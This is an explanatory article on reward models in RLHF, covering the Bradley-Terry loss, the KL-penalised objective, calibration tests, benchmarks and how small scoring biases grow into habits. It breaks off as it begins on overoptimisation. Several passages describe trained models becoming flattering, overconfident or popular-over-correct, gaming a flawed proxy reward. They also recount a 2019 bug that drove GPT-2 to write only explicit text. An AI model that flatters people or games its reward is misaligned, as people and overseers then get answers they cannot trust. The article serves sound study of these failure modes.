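# Reward models in RLHF and the unintended behaviour they can train into language models

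## What is a reward model and what does it do in training?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It lets developers train for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone, because people only have to recognise them. Its weakness is that the scores are estimates, which can differ from what people actually think. If the scores are too high for flattering or long answers, training can make the language model more flattering or long-winded than anyone wanted.

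### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with a pretrained language model. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers improve its predictions by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, on a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This makes it good at continuing documents, which is different from answering people. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because that is what comes next on many web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in GPT-3, using three steps that are still a good way to explain RLHF.

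Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its labelling work and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model already answers like an assistant. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the poor demonstrations in the set along with the good ones.

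Next, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank them by preference. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The developers train the reward model on these pairs.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model takes the place of human judges because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two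 million responses through this loop. They had 5,000 human judgments for a task about writing style and 60,000 for summarising.

### Why people compare responses and do not grade them

Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute scores in early experiments and found that people struggled to give consistent ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge short video clips of simulated robots and video games, and also found that consistent comparisons were much easier to get than consistent scores.

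They also ran a version with a computer in place of the person, which removed human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons still did much better than one that learned from the true scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On the Atari video games, neither kind had a consistent advantage. So the general case for comparisons is mostly that people find them easier to give than scores.

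Both people and AI models also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF. Lambert gives this as a core intuition for why the method works.

Comparisons lose information. Some labelling interfaces let people record how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have often reduced the answer to "A" or "B" before training. The preferred response may also be wrong, since when both responses are wrong the label records only which one was less bad.

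People also disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues report the same figure for the researchers on their own team. A reward model therefore trains on labels that partly contradict one another. It cannot get every label right, so it should aim to predict the share of people who would choose each response.

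### How a language model comes to output one number

Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, because judging a response requires a grasp of language. A language model turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers that summarises the token and what came before it. The last layer turns each vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues used, that is 50,257 scores.

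To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with a much smaller one that has a single output. The new layer multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. The developers feed in the prompt and response together and take the score at the final token, where the vector can contain information from the whole text. The new layer's weights start out random, so the score is meaningless until the model is trained on comparisons.

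The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times in four. Since a neural network can output any number, including a negative one, developers write the strength as e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

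P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate each player's chance of winning.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

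loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 69% of the time. If the labeller did choose A, the loss is −log 0.69, which is 0.37 (the logarithm is the natural one). If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Other gaps work the same way:

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the labeller chose A | Loss if the labeller chose B |
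|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A confident prediction adds almost nothing to the loss when it is right and a lot when it is wrong. The size of the gap between the two scores therefore comes to reflect how strongly labellers favour one response, even though each label is only an "A" or a "B". If 69% of labellers choose A and 31% choose B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.8 higher than B's. With a larger gap, the extra loss on the B labels would outweigh the reduction on the A labels, and with a smaller gap the reverse would be true.

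The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes the example scores to 101.2 and 100.4 but leaves the gap, the prediction and the loss the same. Doubling the original scores to 2.4 and 0.8, however, doubles the gap and raises the predicted preference from 69% to 83%. Because adding a constant changes nothing, a single score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. Labellers never compared responses to different prompts, so the comparisons also don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the responses their labellers had written averaged zero.

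Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted labellers' preferences. The models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers whose choices had been in the training data, and 69.6% of the time for other labellers. That is close to how often two labellers agreed with each other.

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation. It predicts that people will almost never choose the lower-scored response when the scores are far apart, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. The formula also gives each response a single score, although *Lecture 8* of the same course notes that people's preferences have many dimensions, drift over time,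 and depend on context and wording. Preferences can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

Some developers have also tried to use the strength of each preference, which the plain loss leaves out. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the loss that required a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the labeller had marked a stronger preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this term for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew.

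### Training the policy on the score

The simplest plan would be to push the policy towards whatever scores highest. Developers hold it back with a second term. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Training then tries to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expected reward is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The KL penalty is often small. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a rival training algorithm, used a β of 0.05 for summaries of Reddit posts. With that β,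 a response that has become ten times as likely as before gets a penalty of 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12, compared with the better response's lead of 0.8 in the example above.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues, whose labellers judged only style, also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The objective has an exact solution, in which a response's probability grows exponentially with its score. No one can compute this solution over all possible responses, so developers use algorithms that approach it by trial and error.

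Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores each one. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO makes a response's tokens more likely if it scores better than expected and less likely if it scores worse. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to change a token's probability by much more than a set proportion, often 20%, before the policy writes a new batch.

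Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. If four responses score 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4, the average is 0.4, so GRPO makes the one at 1.2 more likely and the one at −0.4 less likely, while the two at 0.4 don't affect the update. The standard version also divides by the spread of scores within the group, so a group of nearly equal responses can affect the update as much as a group with large differences.

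In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores affects which response is chosen, and the policy's weights don't change. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling.

### How RLHF developed

Modern RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. Nine hundred choices, which took less than an hour to make, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, but their summariser mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which they had not intended. This was perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick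 check on accuracy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely and got better results. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-weight model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to instructions of all kinds in 2022. Their labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year.

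### What developers train on now

In the 2022 recipe, the preference score was the only reward, apart from the KL penalty. Developers have since added others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was updating ChatGPT's models in spring 2025. It fine-tuned a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The signals reflected, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. OpenAI gave no weights, but wrote that the choice and weighting of signals shape the trained model's behaviour and that each signal "has its quirks".

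Research papers from 2026 state more explicitly how they calculate the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses GRPO with a combined reward to train a model that searches for sources and writes reports. The largest weight goes to a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks the report against. Smaller weights go to the report's format, the quality of its citations and the use of search tools. The reward includes no learned preference score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write such rubrics, and part of its reward depends on human preferences. The model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, and the rest of the reward comes from a format check and an AI judge. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers keep the RLHF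 objective but replace the reward model with an automatic check, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Direct preference optimisation also has no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the leading models, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

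When a developer adds several signals together, the policy trains on the total. Suppose a preference score has a weight of 0.8 and a format check 0.2. A change that lowers the preference score by 0.1 and raises the format score by 0.5 adds 0.02 to the total, so training will favour it even though people like the result a little less.

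## When is a reward model miscalibrated, and how is that measured?

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people will choose the higher-scored one. A reward model is miscalibrated if people choose that response more or less often than predicted. Researchers also use the word for at least three other faults, and a test that finds one fault can miss the others.

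### Four different faults

A reward model is miscalibrated when its predicted preference rates don't match people's choices. If it predicts a 90% preference for the higher-scored response in a group of comparisons, it is overconfident if people choose that response in only 75% of them and underconfident if they choose it in 97%. The same model can be overconfident about poems and underconfident about recipes.

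The scores can be on the wrong scale, with every gap too large or too small by the same factor. This doesn't change the order of the responses, but it does affect training. RLHF weighs the score against a KL penalty, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β. Even a reward model with accurate predictions can end up on the wrong scale if a developer rescales its scores or keeps a β that suited a different reward model.

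A reward model's scores can depend on a spurious feature, meaning one that raises the score without making the response better. For example, one of two equally good responses may score higher because it is longer or more flattering.

A developer who combines several reward signals can also give them the wrong weights, even if each signal is accurate by itself. If user ratings count for too much and correctness for too little, training will teach the model to give popular answers in place of some correct ones. Testing each reward model separately won't find this fault, because the fault is in the weights.

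If the labels record the wrong thing, the resulting problem can look like miscalibration of the reward model, but it is a separate one. For example, if labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a perfectly calibrated reward model will predict that preference and give the confident wrong answer a higher score. Checking the model's predictions against more labels of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

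The other problem is a chatbot whose stated confidence is miscalibrated, such as one that claims to be 90% sure of its answers when only 60% of them are right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) separates research on this problem from research on whether reward models are calibrated. A reward model that favours confident wording can train a chatbot to overstate its confidence, but the calibration of each has to be measured separately.

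### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Researchers check the predicted preference rates on comparisons that the reward model has not trained on. They sort these comparisons into bins by predicted preference, then compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of comparisons in which people made the predicted choice. A reliability diagram plots the prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Where a model predicts more than 50%, points below the diagonal mean that it is overconfident.

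The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed_b − predicted_b|.

Here n is the number of comparisons and n_b is the number in bin b. The ECE is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin.

As an invented example, suppose that all of a reward model's score gaps are twice as large as they should be. A test on 1,000 comparisons might then give these results:

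| Score gap | Comparisons | Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | Share who chose it | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 400 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.8 | 300 | 69% | 60% | 9 points | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 200 | 88% | 73% | 15 points | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 1.0 point |

The contributions add up to 8.7 points, so the ECE is 0.087. Halving every score would reduce it to zero, since a gap of 2 would become a gap of 1, which predicts 73%. The halved scores would rank every pair of responses as before.

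The observed share depends on the order in which researchers list the two responses. If the response people preferred always came first, the share would be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model's scores are, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. The table above avoids it by always listing the higher-scored response first.

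A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model which always predicts the average result can have an ECE of zero. For comparisons counted in both orders, that means predicting 50% every time, which is useless for training. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 or 0), penalises this by giving such a model 0.25. The model in the table gets about 0.23, or 0.22 after its scores are halved. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score usually stays above zero even when calibration is perfect, because individual choices remain unpredictable.

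Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a reward model predicts, for each of 200 comparisons, a 70% chance that people will prefer the response it scores higher. In 100 of them the higher-scored response is the longer one, and people choose it 60% of the time. In the other 100 it is the shorter one, and people choose it 80% of the time. The average is 70%, so the point lies on the diagonal even though the model gives too much credit for length. Thies and colleagues describe the same effect with a weather forecast that predicts a 30% chance of rain in two situations. If the true chance is 20% in one and 40% in the other, the forecast is wrong in each situation but right on average. Researchers would have to draw separate diagrams for the two kinds of comparison to detect the undue credit for length.

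### How well calibrated are reward models?

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked the calibration of reward models that Anthropic had trained on crowdworkers' choices between chatbot responses. The models trained only on comparisons about helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

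Calibration mattered to Bai and colleagues because they used the scores directly as rewards. If the scores are calibrated, a policy's average score predicts how often people will prefer it to another model. They said this holds only if the people resemble the crowdworkers and the scores lie within the range that the test covered. Reinforcement learning tends to push scores outside that range, since its purpose is to raise them. Bai and colleagues also found that the reward models were less accurate at choosing between two high-scoring responses, and warned that a higher reward there does not necessarily mean a better response.

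The reward model was well calibrated on average but still made a few confident errors. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the better response 86% of the time, and its three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly favoured a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors over an admission of not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written the fluent explanation themselves, while the training data contained only responses written by models, which may explain the error.

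More recent measurements are harder to summarise because they use different measures. *RewardUQ* tested several designs on *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. In the reliability diagrams for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, the ECE stayed below 0.1. The smaller models' predictions clustered near 50%, and these models were slightly overconfident when they predicted a clear preference. But *RewardUQ* had first excluded any training settings that gave an ECE above 0.05 on other data, so the result is weak evidence about reward models that were not selected for calibration.

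*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for its baseline, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, and 5.2% for the best version of its method. This test used RewardBench too, but checked the models against labels that sorted responses into bad, normal and good. Its figures therefore don't measure the calibration of score gaps and can't be compared directly with those of RewardUQ.

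Thies and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry reward models on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the rankings by calibration and by accuracy did not match completely. The match was closest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. Their test compares predictions with which answer is correct, not with the share of people who would choose it, so a reward model could do well on it and still misjudge how evenly people are divided over two acceptable answers.

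Some papers use "miscalibrated" in another sense. In *InfAlign* (2024), a reward model is calibrated if a response's score equals its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, so a score of 0.9 means the response ranks above 90% of them. *InfAlign* scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Scores and ranks did not match for most of the prompts, and the size of the mismatch varied between prompts. A reward model could make perfect Bradley-Terry predictions and still fail this test, because those predictions depend on the gaps between scores, not on ranks.

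### Two identical rankings can train different policies

Developers often judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. This ignores the size of the gaps, which affects training. Multiply every score by a positive number c, and the RLHF objective becomes

c · (expected reward) − β · KL = c · [expected reward − (β/c) · KL].

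The c outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by c is the same as dividing β by c, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In the exact solution, a response's probability is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so the scores affect the policy only through r/β.

Suppose the reference model can write three responses, each with the same probability, and β is 1. The table gives the best policy for three reward models that all rank A above B and B above C:

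| Scores of A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49.0% | 44.4% | 6.6% |

All three have the same ranking accuracy, and best-of-n sampling would choose the same response with any of them. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the developer could recover the policy in the top row by raising β to 2. With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, no value of β would recover it, because the gap between A and B has shrunk while the gap between A and C has not.

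How much the overall scale of the scores matters in practice depends on the algorithm. The standard version of GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change the update. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores still matter, because dividing every gap by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged.

Scale also matters when a developer adds several signals together, because each signal's effect on the total depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. A signal with a weight of 0.2 that varies by 10 points can change the total by 2 points, while one with a weight of 0.8 that varies by 1 point can change it by only 0.8.

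Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and added a second reward term, which subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. On the Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer a response that scores 4 points higher 98% of the time, so the penalty was severe. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when λ was 0, so the penalty caused these effects. The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can certify that such a correction has worked.

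### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench* was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It covers chat, reasoning and safety, and measures only ranking accuracy. Later in 2024, Frick, Li and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues built its successor from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Except on ties, each prompt has four responses to choose from, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on a test with two responses. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original. The best model in the paper's table averaged 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise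 instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

The questions about ties have several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow", and partly measure the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If "red" scored far above "green", training would make the policy's answers less varied for no good reason.

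To test whether the benchmark predicts practical results, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling with 16 responses per prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. This fits with how best-of-n uses only the order of the scores a reward model gives to responses.

The benchmark was a much poorer guide to the results of PPO training, which the paper tested with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparison model trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies about as good as the comparison model. The paper cites a similar result by Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models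 with different accuracy did about equally well in PPO.

Some reward models with top scores did not help the policy at all. In these cases, the developers had built the reward model and the policy from different versions of a language model, or had trained the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to these mismatches, and therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy rather than download the model itself. Because they don't attribute the failures to the scale of the scores, the experiment doesn't show how often scale causes problems in practice.

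Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that RLHF results depend on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary across one policy's responses to the same prompt. The reason may be that PPO compares each score with the expected one. If all the policy's responses get almost the same score, there is little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

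### Looking for undue credit

Researchers can test whether a reward model favours a particular feature by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. Bai and colleagues did this with short dialogues in which the assistant completes a sentence such as "The CEO was a lady". They used 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of gendered words, such as "mother" and "father". Scores varied at least as much between words for the same gender as between the two genders, so the test found no substantial gender bias. It covered only very short dialogues, in which one word can be changed without altering anything else. Many features can't be isolated this way. Making a response longer, for example, usually changes its content too.

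Another method uses responses that already exist and separates the effects of their features by regression. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, call the result a "feature imprint". They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features each response had in Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons. Two of the features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were ones the training was meant to reward. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. Then they fitted the equation

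score = a + b₁ · harmless + b₂ · helpful + b₃ · eloquent + … + error,

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each prompt has its own constant a. The coefficient b₃ estimates how many points eloquence adds when the other listed features stay the same.

They compared an open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's comparisons. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training moved the scores in the intended direction, but eloquent responses still earned extra points. Those points may be justified, either because eloquence itself makes a response better or because it accompanies another good quality missing from the list of features. The feature labels came from a language model, and other language models labelled some features differently. The two reward models were small even for 2024, with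 435 million weights each, so their coefficients don't show how current reward models score responses.

In 26% of the comparisons, the reward model still gave the higher score after training to the response that people had rejected. Some of the human labels may be wrong. When the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when the reward model agreed with it both times. But the two models could both make the same mistakes about which responses are helpful, so this doesn't settle whether the labels are wrong.

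Revel and colleagues also had another language model rewrite 1% of the comparisons in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only a positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred response sound less positive, the odds of the reward model switching to the other response rose by 13%.

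Both methods can only find features that researchers already suspect. Christian and colleagues (2025) instead scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete response to a given prompt, then sorted the tokens by score. The top and bottom of the list can reveal words with strangely high or low scores that nobody would have thought to test. But reward models are trained mostly on full responses, so an odd score for a single word may not carry over to a paragraph that contains it.

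## How does a small scoring error become a habit?

Under the RLHF objective, the probability of a response grows exponentially with its score. If a reward model gives a slight bonus to responses with a verbal tic, such as ChatGPT's fondness for the word "goblin", the trained policy may use the tic hundreds of times as often as before. The increase depends on the size of the bonus and on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

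### The best policy under the objective

For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible responses y. Because r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) ).

This would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) were probabilities, but they don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

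π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

### How a bonus changes the frequency of a tic

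Suppose that responses with the tic score s(y) + δ and responses without it score s(y), where δ is the bonus and s covers everything else that the reward model rewards. The odds of the tic are its total probability divided by the total probability of responses without it. Under the best policy they are

e^(δ/β) · [Σ with tic: π_ref(y) · e^(s(y)/β)] / [Σ without tic: π_ref(y) · e^(s(y)/β)].

If s has the same distribution among responses with and without the tic, the average of e^(s/β) is the same in both groups and cancels. Only the original odds remain, so

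new odds = old odds · e^(δ/β).

The following table applies this, with β = 0.05, to a tic that appears in 0.2% of the reference model's responses. The second column gives the Bradley-Terry prediction of how often people would choose a response with the tic over an equally good one without it.

| Bonus δ | Predicted preference for the tic | Factor e^(δ/β) | Share of responses with the tic after training |
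|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 2.7 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 55 | 9.9% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 403 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 22,026 | 98% |

A bonus of 0.3 would rarely reverse the order of two responses that differ clearly in quality, so it is a modest error by the standards of a ranking test. Yet it raises the tic's frequency from one response in 500 to nearly one in two. The same increase would occur without any error if 57.4% of people really liked the tic, because a perfectly calibrated reward model would also give it a bonus of 0.3.

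The KL penalty discourages this change, but it is smaller than the gain from the bonus. Raising the tic's frequency from 0.2% to 45% increases the average score by 0.134 points. It also produces a KL divergence of about 2.1, which at β = 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.105 points.

The result is very sensitive to β. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with scores rescaled to a variance of 1 under the reference model. A bonus of 0.3 on that scale would raise the tic's rate to 3.9% with the first setting and 98% with the second. If a developer then uses the trained policy as the reference model for another round, with the same bonus and β, the odds of the tic grow by the same factor again, so two rounds with a bonus of 0.1 have the same effect as one round with 0.2.

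The rate of spread also depends on the assumption about s. If the tic makes responses worse in ways that the reward model detects, the lower score offsets some of the bonus. If the tic appears mainly in jokes, which already score well, it will spread faster than the table shows.

Best-of-n sampling amplifies a tic in a different way. Suppose the tic appears in 1% of samples and the bonus is large enough that a response with the tic always beats those without it. With 16 samples, the chosen response will have the tic whenever at least one sample does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. With 64 samples, the figure is about 47%. However large the bonus, best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely, whereas the factor e^(δ/β) has no such limit.

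### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training may not reach the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested PPO on a task with a known reward, a classifier's score for how positive a text was. They used the formula to estimate the best achievable score at each KL divergence. After two million responses, the trained policies still scored well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

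PPO and GRPO can also only reinforce responses that the policy writes during training, however high other responses would have scored. A tic that appears in 0.2% of responses occurs about once in a batch of 512, the size that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, so its early growth is slow and partly a matter of luck. As the tic becomes more common, each batch contains more examples to reinforce.

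Training can also depart from the formula in ways that make a habit stronger or broader. Under standard GRPO, even a small bonus can dominate the update when the responses in a group otherwise score nearly the same. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so a habit rewarded on some prompts can appear on others.

### The accident with the reversed sign

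An accident at OpenAI in 2019 showed what the score and the KL penalty each contribute. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, and had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text labellers liked least.

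A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, which suggests that two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, so it still kept the policy close to ordinary language. In the formula, this amounts to replacing e^(r/β) with e^(−r/β). The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI suggested giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

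The reward in the accident was completely wrong, but the accident shows a limit of the KL penalty that also applies when the reward is only slightly wrong. The penalty doesn't measure whether a move away from the reference model is an improvement. It can keep sentences grammatical while the reward determines what they are about.

### Overoptimisation

A policy can also get worse overall while its score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes a great many judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with another reward model.

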